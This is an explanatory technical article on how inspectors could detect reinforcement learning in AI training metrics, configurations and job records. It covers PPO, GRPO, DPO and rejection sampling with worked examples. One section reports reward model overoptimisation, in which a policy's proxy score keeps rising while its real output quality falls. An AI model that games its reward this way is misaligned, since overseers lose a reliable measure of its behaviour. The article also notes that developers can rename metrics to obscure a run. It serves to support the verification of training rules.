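# Signs of reinforcement learning in training metrics and configuration files

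## What a training run records and what makes it reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. They first used it mainly to align answers with human preferences, and later also to train agents, which search the web, run code or operate other software over many steps. Every reinforcement learning run leaves records on the developer's machines.

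Some proposals for governing AI would let developers build tools but forbid them to train autonomous agents. Enforcing such a rule requires a way to check what a developer trained. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for monitoring AI chips in which developers would store a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. He wrote that inspectors could then determine, among other things, the fraction of steps trained by reinforcement learning. Much of the inspection work is the same whatever the rule. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must identify which models, data and code a developer used before they can test them. The later phases of training also matter more than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,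 2026) found that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. Everything below assumes that the recorded numbers are true and does not address developers who falsify them.

### Three kinds of record

Take an invented run in which a developer trains a small language model on mathematics problems. The training program writes out a handful of numbers at every step, each under a name that the developer chose. Each such sequence is a metric series, and three rows of the log might look like this:

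```
step   loss     grad_norm   reward   reward_std   kl      entropy
100    0.0003   0.12        0.30     0.46         0.004   0.71
200   -0.0001   0.10        0.41     0.49         0.011   0.64
300    0.0002   0.11        0.52     0.50         0.019   0.58
```

The configuration file holds the settings with which the run started:

```
model: example-7b
prompts: maths_problems.jsonl
algorithm: grpo
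answers_per_prompt: 4
kl_coefficient: 0.001
learning_rate: 1e-6
```

Here "grpo" stands for group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Real settings look much the same. An example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used open-source training library, specifies 16 answers per prompt, a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, a KL coefficient of 0.001 and two scoring functions.

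The job record comes from the cluster, the pool of machines on which the run took place, and lists which processes ran where and when:

```
job 4127    start 09:02    end 21:47
node 0-3    train.py          32 GPUs
node 4      serve_model.py     8 GPUs
```

This layout copies a script in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, another page of the same manual. The script trains a 70-billion-parameter model on four machines and reserves a fifth machine for generating text.

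### A supervised step and a reinforcement learning step

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given target texts. A step begins with text that already exists, say questions with good answers. The training program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for each target token given the tokens before it. The loss is the cross-entropy

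$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the target token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A target token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; at probability 0.9 it adds 0.11. The program then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. The next batch comes from the same file, whatever the model has learned in the meantime. Because no probability exceeds 1, this loss never falls below zero. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the library's program for supervised fine-tuning, logs the loss together with the size of the gradient, the learning rate, the share of target tokens that the model ranked first, and an entropy.

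In reinforcement learning the file need contain only prompts. The model in training goes by the name of policy, because one can see it as a rule that gives a probability to each possible output, and it writes the answers itself. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the end, that the policy generates for training is a rollout. A person, another model or a program then scores the rollout, and that score is the reward. From the rewards the algorithm computes advantages, which measure how much better a rollout or a single token did than expected. It updates the weights, and the policy with its new weights generates the next batch. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives the form of update that these algorithms have in common:

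$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the output $a$ more likely after the text $s$. The factor $\Psi$, a number that is usually the advantage, sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it.

A supervised update fits the same formula, with $a$ copied from a file and $\Psi$ equal to 1 for every target token. The update is always meant to make the target text more likely. In reinforcement learning, a positive advantage has the same effect, a zero advantage has no effect, and a negative advantage makes the text less likely.

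Suppose the policy in the invented run writes four answers to one problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The group's average, 0.25, is a simple estimate of the expected reward. Subtracting it gives advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. GRPO then divides these by the group's standard deviation, 0.43, which gives about 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The policy has just written all four answers itself, and the update moves it towards the right one and away from the others. Other algorithms estimate the expected reward differently. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dominated the early years, trains a second network, the critic, to predict it.

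The essential difference is therefore that the model produces the training data during the run and a score determines the weight given to each example, which can be negative. Some methods meet only part of this description. In offline reinforcement learning, developers train on a fixed collection of scored answers that another model, or an older version of the same one, wrote before the run began, so the data are weighted but not fresh. Conversely, if a developer scores fresh answers 0 or 1 and subtracts no average, the wrong answers drop out of the formula, leaving a supervised step on the right answers. Lambert also notes that keeping the generated text exactly up to date with the model's weights slows training substantially, so practical systems learn from the output of a slightly older copy.

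### KL divergence and entropy

Many developers also want to keep the policy from drifting too far from where it started. They keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and penalise distance from it. The copy is the reference policy, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between policy and reference. Entropy concerns the policy alone and measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are. With natural logarithms both come out in nats:

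$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}, \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\pi(x).$$

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" and "no". The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Entropy has fallen from 0.69 nats to 0.50. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19 nats. Reversing the two models gives 0.22 nats, so interpreting a KL figure requires knowing their order in the formula.

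The meaning of a logged KL divergence also depends on which two models the developer compared. The divergence between the policy and its frozen reference copy measures drift since that copy was made, while the divergence between the policy and the copy that generated the latest rollouts covers only the last few updates. A metric labeled only "kl" could be either.

No training program computes the exact figure for whole answers, because there are far too many possible answers to sum over. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* explains that practitioners estimate it from samples, and that the simplest estimate can be negative even though the true value cannot. In the two-token example, each sampled "no" contributes ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, so a sample with too many of them gives a negative estimate. Hugging Face's program for GRPO instead computes $r -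 \ln r - 1$ for each sampled token, where $r$ is the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's. Both values are positive, 0.095 for "yes" and 0.584 for "no", and their average under the policy's probabilities is again 0.19.

According to PyTorch's manual page for this formula, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the model in question. On text from any other source, the same code still prints a plausible non-negative number, but that number no longer estimates either KL divergence. A KL series computed this way is therefore meaningful when the model wrote the text, but finding one in a log does not prove that the model wrote the text.

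Entropy is an even weaker sign. Both of Hugging Face's programs log it under that name, but one computes it over the fixed target text and the other over the generated answers, so an entropy column by itself does little to distinguish the two kinds of training.

### One step or many

Reinforcement learning does not by itself produce an agent. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, draw the line with the mathematics of decision processes, in which an actor in some state picks an action, receives a reward and passes to a new state. Single-turn training is the degenerate case. The only state is the prompt, the only action is the whole answer, and the process ends there, so the number of steps $T$ is 1. The aim is to maximise the expected score of one answer:

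$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r(a)\,].$$

In agentic training $T$ is greater than 1. At turn $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$ that the model cannot see in full; it could be the contents of a computer or a website. The model receives an observation $o_t$, such as the text of a page, and chooses an action $a_t$, and the action may change the state. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes explicit what the choice depends on, namely everything that has passed so far: all earlier observations and actions, in order, and the newest observation. Training then maximises a sum over the turns,

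$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

A model can be trained to repair faulty software in a single-turn or an agentic version of the task. In the single-turn version, the prompt contains the faulty file, the model writes a corrected one, and a program runs the tests to compute the reward. The model never sees the test results during that attempt. In the agentic version, the model opens and reads the file, changes it, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, all within one rollout. Both versions execute code on a dedicated machine, so the presence of such a machine doesn't show which version is in use. The task is agentic if the model receives the machine's output before the attempt ends.

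Lambert describes two common ways to treat a single answer, either as one action or as a long series of actions, one per token. On the token-by-token view, even a one-word reply may take several steps, and a chain of reasoning takes tens of thousands. But each new state in that series is only the old text plus the token the model has just chosen, with nothing added from outside. The $T$ that separates agentic from single-turn training therefore has to count exchanges with something outside the model, and even a very long answer counts as one exchange.

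Rewards are a poor guide to whether training is single-turn or multi-turn. The survey's formula allows a reward for progress at each turn, but *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a system for training agents over many turns, gives one score between 0 and 1 when the interaction ends. Averaged over a batch, these scores produce the same sort of curve as single-turn training.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a definition in words, based on autonomous capabilities such as planning, memory and self-reflection. An inspector could hardly identify these from a log, but a program can count turns and observations. However, the formal definition is broad. A model that learns to call a calculator once and then answer already satisfies $T > 1$, and few people would call it an autonomous agent. A ban would need a stricter threshold than the formal definition provides.

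### Names, relations and structures

Some signs of reinforcement learning in a developer's records are easier for the developer to change than others. The names in the invented log are the easiest. Hugging Face's library calls the average score "reward", while RLinf, another open-source training framework, calls it "rollout/rewards" and logs the average advantage as "rollout/advantages_mean", as RLinf's *Training Metrics* shows. Renaming "reward" to "quality_1" takes a minute and does not affect the training.

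Numerical relations between recorded values hold whatever the values are called. In the invented log every reward is 0 or 1, so an average of $m$ fixes the standard deviation at $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$: an average of 0.30 goes with 0.46, and 0.41 with 0.49. This relation is weak evidence of reinforcement learning, since a log of right and wrong predictions in supervised training would show it too. Other relations follow from the algorithm. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, as 0.75 and three times −0.25 do. If every answer counts equally and the program makes one update per batch, the advantages cancel in the printed loss, leaving only any small KL penalty. They don't cancel in the gradient, because each multiplies a different direction. The user who started the Hugging Face forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* posted a log line with this pattern, with a loss of 0.0,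 a gradient norm of 0.098 and an average reward of 1.686. In a supervised run, a cross-entropy of zero would come with a gradient of zero, because the model would have nothing left to learn.

A structure is an arrangement of processes and data flows that the algorithm requires. Here, something has to generate text with recent weights and something has to score it. The scored text then has to reach the program that computes the update, and the new weights have to return to the generator. In the invented job record, the process on node 4 is the visible part of this loop. Developers have some choice of layout. Hugging Face's library can also run the generating software inside the training process, on the same chips, and does so by default. The job record then lists one program instead of two, but that program still has to pause training to generate text before each new batch.

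## 2017 to 2022: reward, KL and value curves in training from human feedback

The first recognisable set of signs came from work on tasks that people can judge but nobody can write a scoring rule for. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of short video clips in which a program played an Atari game or moved a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. They trained a network, called a reward model, to predict these choices and used its output as the reward. Their runs had a learned reward to log but lacked most of the later signs, because they used algorithms older than PPO and had no earlier model to stay close to.

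*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on games and simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) combined PPO with a reward model and applied both to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, which extended the method from summaries to a broad range of written instructions.

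A run in this style works with four networks: the policy, its frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, the reward model and the critic the same size, so the job needed several times the memory of supervised fine-tuning. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, later reproduced the summarisation work with open models and published their settings. Written as a configuration file, the main ones are:

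```
episodes: 1000000
batch_size: 512
learning_rate: 3e-6
kl_coefficient: 0.05
discount_gamma: 1.0
gae_lambda: 0.95
updates_per_batch: 4
policy_clip: 0.2
value_clip: 0.2
value_coefficient: 0.1
sampling_temperature: 0.7
```

An inspector can't use the learning rate to tell PPO from supervised fine-tuning, because Huang and colleagues used the same one for both. Most of the entries below it have no function in a supervised run, and each of these corresponds to a part of the PPO step that has its own series in the log.

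### The score and the KL penalty

Once the policy has answered a batch of prompts, the reward model reads each answer and returns one number, the score. The training program then subtracts the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. In the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used, the total reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

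where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ the penalty coefficient. Suppose an answer scores 1.2 and has a log-ratio of 8 nats, which means that the policy was about 3,000 times as likely to write it as the reference policy. With $\beta$ at 0.05 the penalty is 0.4 and the total reward 0.8. Averaged over many of the policy's answers, the log-ratio estimates the KL divergence from the reference.

This part of the step yields a score, a KL to the reference policy and a total, and the total always equals the score minus $\beta$ times the KL. Three columns in that relation, whatever their names, are fairly good evidence of a penalised reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that scores for text from the starting model had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the score curve begins near zero. They also gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place,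 and Huang and colleagues gave the same score to summaries that never reached an end marker. A histogram of scores from such a run can have a spike at exactly −1.

The coefficient may itself be a series. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so for some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ after each batch to steer the KL towards a target:

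$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 8, the relative error is 0.33. The rule caps this at 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%, from 0.05 to 0.051. The coefficient therefore rises when the KL is above target and falls when it is below, by at most 2% at a time. A supervised run would be unlikely to show this pattern by accident.

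### The critic and the advantages

The score comes only at the end of the answer, but the update needs an advantage for every token. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes the usual way to divide the reward, in which each token receives its own share of the KL penalty and the last token also receives the score. At each token, the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. This prediction is the value $V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the text so far.

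Most PPO runs on language models combine rewards and values by generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots. It first measures how much each token changed the outlook,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and then adds up these surprises from token $t$ to the end, giving less weight to the later ones:

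$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Let the answer with score 1.2 consist of only four tokens, with log-ratios that sum to 8, and let the critic make the predictions in the fourth column. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$:

| Token | Log-ratio | Reward | Value | Surprise δ | Advantage | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
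| 2 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

The rewards sum to 0.8, as before. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ the first token's advantage would be 0.30, the total reward minus the critic's prediction of 0.50. This estimate does not require an accurate critic, but it is noisy. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage would be 0.05, which is less noisy but wrong if the critic is wrong.

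The last column, the return, is the advantage plus the value and is the critic's training target. The value loss is the squared difference between the critic's prediction and the return, here 0.050 on average. A related series, explained variance, is one minus the ratio of that error to the variance of the returns. It is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a critic no better than a constant guess.

On their own, these two curves resemble the log of any network that learns to predict a number, but their relationship to the other columns is more informative. The average return minus the average value has to equal the average advantage, and in the table 0.947 − 0.725 is 0.222. Many programs obscure this relationship by whitening the advantages, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation before the update. If the developer logs the advantages after whitening, their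 mean stays near 0 and their standard deviation near 1 throughout training, however the rewards change. These flat series would look like a broken measurement to someone who did not know about whitening.

### Clipping and the KL to the previous policy

PPO reuses each batch. Huang and colleagues made four updates on every batch of answers before collecting new ones, and by the second update the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote them. The algorithm tracks the difference for each token with the ratio

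$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it generated the batch. It then maximises

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big].$$

The first token has an advantage of 0.27. If its probability was 0.20 when the policy generated it and is 0.25 after the first update, the ratio is 1.25. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the formula caps the ratio at 1.2, so raising the probability further brings no gain and this token stops contributing to the weight updates. The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose ratio lies outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If the ratios for the four tokens are 1.25, 1.10, 1.05 and 1.02, the clip fraction is 0.25.

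The same ratios give a second KL divergence, between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. A common estimate is half the average squared logarithm of the ratio, which here is 0.008 nats per token. In the same rollout, the divergence from the reference policy is 2 nats per token, about 260 times as much. The gap is wider still in logs, which usually sum the reference KL over the whole answer but average the previous-policy KL over tokens.

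During the first update on a batch, the current and previous policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and both the clip fraction and the previous-policy KL are zero. Huang and colleagues switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it would have made the ratios differ from 1. If a developer makes only one update per batch, both metrics are zero throughout training. These zeros aren't evidence that the policy has stopped learning or that the run didn't use reinforcement learning.

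The KL from the previous policy and the KL from the reference policy are easy to confuse because papers use the same terms for both. Besides clipping, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested a version of PPO with a "KL penalty", also with a coefficient $\beta$ and a target, but it penalizes the distance from the previous policy. They doubled or halved $\beta$ when the KL missed the target by a factor of more than 1.5. Their targets were between 0.003 and 0.03 nats, while Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats from the reference policy. A coefficient that doubles or halves therefore indicates a penalty on the distance from the previous policy, and one that changes by at most 2% at a time indicates a penalty on the distance from the reference. The KL curve also helps to tell them apart, since only the distance from the reference builds up over the run.

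The full PPO objective is the clipped objective minus the value loss times a coefficient, plus an optional entropy bonus that discourages the policy from settling on a few answers too early. Ziegler and colleagues noted that the penalty for diverging from the reference policy partly has the same effect.

### A specimen: early logs of the TRL library

Early versions of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, recorded nearly all of these quantities by default. The *Logging* page of the manual lists the keys. The table gives the values that the four-token rollout would produce if it were the whole batch.

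| Log key | Quantity | Value | Could a supervised run record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ppo/mean_scores` | Reward-model score | 1.2 | Yes, by scoring sample answers as a test |
| `objective/kl` | KL to the reference policy | 8 | Yes, by comparing samples with a frozen copy |
| `objective/kl_coef` | Penalty coefficient β | 0.05 | Yes, if it penalises drift |
| `ppo/mean_non_score_reward` | KL penalty within the reward | −0.4 | No |
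| `ppo/returns/mean` | Target for the critic | 0.95 | No |
| `ppo/val/error` | Critic's squared error | 0.050 | No |
| `ppo/policy/advantages_mean` | Average advantage | 0.22 before whitening | No |
| `ppo/policy/clipfrac` | Share of clipped tokens | 0.25 | No |
| `ppo/policy/approxkl` | KL to the previous policy | 0.008 | Only as an extra measurement |
| `ppo/policy/entropy` | Entropy of the policy | not given | Yes |

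A supervised run assigns no rewards along a text, so it has no returns for a critic to predict and no advantages. A developer could compare successive versions of a supervised model on a fixed text and log the ratios, but training would not use or clip them. Offline reinforcement learning, however, could produce every series marked "No" from stored answers, so these series are stronger evidence that the run weighted data by reward than that the policy generated its own data.

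The page also describes two different KL metrics, `objective/kl` and `ppo/policy/approxkl`, in almost the same words, as the divergence between the old and new policies. Its advice on `objective/kl`, however, makes clear that this metric measures divergence from the reference policy. A later version of Hugging Face's *Logging* corrects the description and warns that the divergence between consecutive policies is a different quantity. An inspector who relied on the earlier version could mistake a drift of 8 nats over a whole run for the effect of a single update.

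This log is typical of its period. GRPO later removed the critic, and some developers also removed the penalty for diverging from the reference policy, as in *DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models.

### Reward against KL

The curves also move together in ways that don't follow from the formulas. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The reward-model score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL from the initial policy, so quadrupling the KL went with about twice the gain in score. The smaller models were less stable, and some of their runs ended early.

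Their explanation is that for a small change in the policy, the expected score changes in proportion, while the KL grows with the square of the change because it is at its minimum, zero, where the two policies coincide. In the two-token vocabulary of "yes" and "no", suppose "yes" scores 1, "no" scores 0, and each starts with a probability of 0.5. Raising the probability of "yes" to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 increases the expected score by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, at KL values of 0.020, 0.082 and 0.193 nats. The gain divided by the square root of the KL is nearly constant, at 0.71, 0.70 and 0.68.

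The penalty had almost no effect on this. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001 and typically saw KL values below 100 nats, which makes the penalty less than 0.1, and they suspected that it was unnecessary. A developer who drops the penalty but still records the KL can therefore produce the same line. The argument also extends beyond PPO to any training that gradually moves a model towards text that the reward model scores highly, including supervised training on well-chosen answers.

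The straight line describes the score that the policy is trained on. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens during this training to the quality that the reward model is supposed to measure. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy, usually of 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores. They used a KL penalty in only one experiment.

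The proxy score kept rising, and the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants and $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient. The formula puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the KL reaches 20 nats. It is down to 1.35 at 64 nats and back at its starting level at about 148. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$ and so a later decline. A policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as the one of 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. They also warned that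 the formula probably fails close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

An ordinary training log contains only the proxy score, so an inspector would see that score rise but would not see the quality of the output fall. In two runs by Huang and colleagues, 1-billion-parameter policies reached a KL of about 50 and 85 nats from the reference and earned a higher total reward than other runs. However, GPT, serving as an independent judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and one of the policies had begun running words together without spaces. If a developer's records contain both a training score and a separate evaluation, and the two diverge as the KL grows, someone has probably optimised the model hard against the training scorer. Gao and colleagues caution against using the KL to compare how hard different methods have optimised, because it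 grows at very different rates under different methods.

Reward can follow a similar rise and fall without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a program generates $n$ answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues fitted its reward curve as $R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Best-of-n can be distinguished by its low KL, which is exactly $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 10 nats even for 60,000 answers per prompt. Reaching 50 nats would take more than $10^{22}$ answers, so best-of-n sampling could not have produced the runs by Huang and colleagues.

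Scale does not rule out methods that train on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers and generate nothing during the run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A quadratic in $d$, the form for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is weak evidence for which method was used. The shape also does not single out PPO among reinforcement learning algorithms. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), an algorithm from a different family produced reward curves close to PPO's on two standard tasks.

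The lack of a smooth curve of reward against KL does not rule out reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots this curve for ordinary PPO training, and it has a hook because the policy first drifts too far from the reference and then comes partway back.

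## 2022 to 2024: logs that mislead about whether a run is reinforcement learning

In a PPO log, a series called "reward" comes from a program that generates answers and scores them. Between 2022 and 2024, developers adopted methods whose logs don't follow this pattern. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) logs "rewards" but trains on a fixed file, without generating or scoring answers. Rejection sampling generates and scores answers, but then passes the best ones to an ordinary supervised run, whose log may contain only a cross-entropy loss. An inspector who only searched logs for the word "reward" would probably misclassify both.

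### Rewards without scoring

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to remove the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning stage from training on human preferences. They started from the same aim as PPO with a KL penalty, which is to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. For any reward function $r$, the policy that does this best is

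$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy then gives them 0.73 and 0.27. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

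Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless for real text, but preference data don't require it. People compare two answers to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such comparisons, they prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The subtraction cancels the term with $Z$ and leaves, for each answer, the implicit reward

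$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. They differ by 1, as the original rewards do. DPO minimises $-\ln\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l))$ over a file of preferred and rejected answers.

PPO's penalty uses the same log-ratio as DPO's reward, but with the opposite sign. If an answer has a log-ratio of 8 nats and $\beta$ is 0.05, a PPO run subtracts 0.4 from the answer's reward, whereas a DPO run logs a reward of 0.4.

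Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for the library's DPO program, lists four series under "rewards": the average for preferred answers, the average for rejected ones, the margin between them, and the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a pair whose log-ratios have moved to 2 and −3 nats would appear like this:

| Log key | First step | Later |
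|---|---|---|
| `rewards/chosen` | 0 | 0.2 |
| `rewards/rejected` | 0 | −0.3 |
| `rewards/margins` | 0 | 0.5 |
| `loss` | 0.693 | 0.474 |

By default, the reference model is a copy of the starting policy, so every implicit reward starts at 0 and the loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.693. A reader can identify DPO fairly well from these starting values and the fixed relation between margin and loss, whatever the developer calls the columns. This test applies only to the original DPO loss, and the library offers more than a dozen variants.

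Programs also differ in how they print the margin. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, from the manual for a commercial training service, shows a log with a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The rewards differ by 0.0215, ten times the printed margin. The average loss over many pairs can't be lower than the loss at the average margin, which is 0.692 for a margin of 0.0021 and 0.682 for 0.0215. The log's loss is 0.684, so only the larger margin fits. The program may have multiplied the margin by a $\beta$ of 0.1 a second time before printing it.

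The values can look odd to anyone who expects scores. In the Hugging Face forum thread *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user whose chosen reward had risen to 15 and whose rejected reward had fallen to −35 asked what these numbers meant. If $\beta$ was 0.1, the policy had become $e^{150}$ times as likely as the reference to write the preferred text. According to the manual, DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected answers less likely rather than preferred ones more likely, so training can succeed even if the "reward" for preferred answers stays flat.

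Whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning depends partly on the definition. Rafailov and colleagues call it free of reinforcement learning, while von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide to monitoring training runs, groups it with PPO and GRPO. DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, as a negative advantage would. But the policy generates no answers during the run, so the configuration file needs no sampling temperature or number of answers per prompt. The file does contain a `beta` setting, which is also Hugging Face's name for the KL coefficient in GRPO.

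A developer can also run DPO in rounds, each time having the latest model write new pairs of answers, labeling them, and training again. Each round produces the same kind of log as training on an old file, even though the model is now learning from its own recent answers. Hugging Face's program accepts pairs that contain tool calls and the tools' responses, so a developer can use DPO to change how an agent acts without running the agent during training.

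### Generation and scoring without rewards in the log

Some methods separate generation from training altogether. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training autonomous agents, describes the process they share. The developer generates attempts, removes the poor ones with a reward model or a checking program, and runs standard supervised fine-tuning on the rest. STaR (2022), ReST-EM and RAFT (2023) all work this way, and Meta used a version called rejection sampling for its Llama 2 models. Researchers often call repeated rounds of this process expert iteration.

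The versions differ in ways that affect the records. RAFT generates several answers per prompt, keeps those with the highest reward and continues training the current model. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) write in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that STaR generates only one answer per problem and, for hard problems, puts the correct result in the prompt so that the model only has to supply the reasoning. STaR also restarts from the original pre-trained model each round, so its last training job looks like a single supervised run on a base model, even though earlier versions of that model wrote the data.

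In the earlier example, only the first of four answers to a mathematics problem is right. GRPO gives the wrong answers negative weights, whereas RAFT discards them and gives the right one a weight of 1. With RAFT, the training program then logs the cross-entropy of that one answer, which is the same kind of series it would log if it were training on a human teacher's solution.

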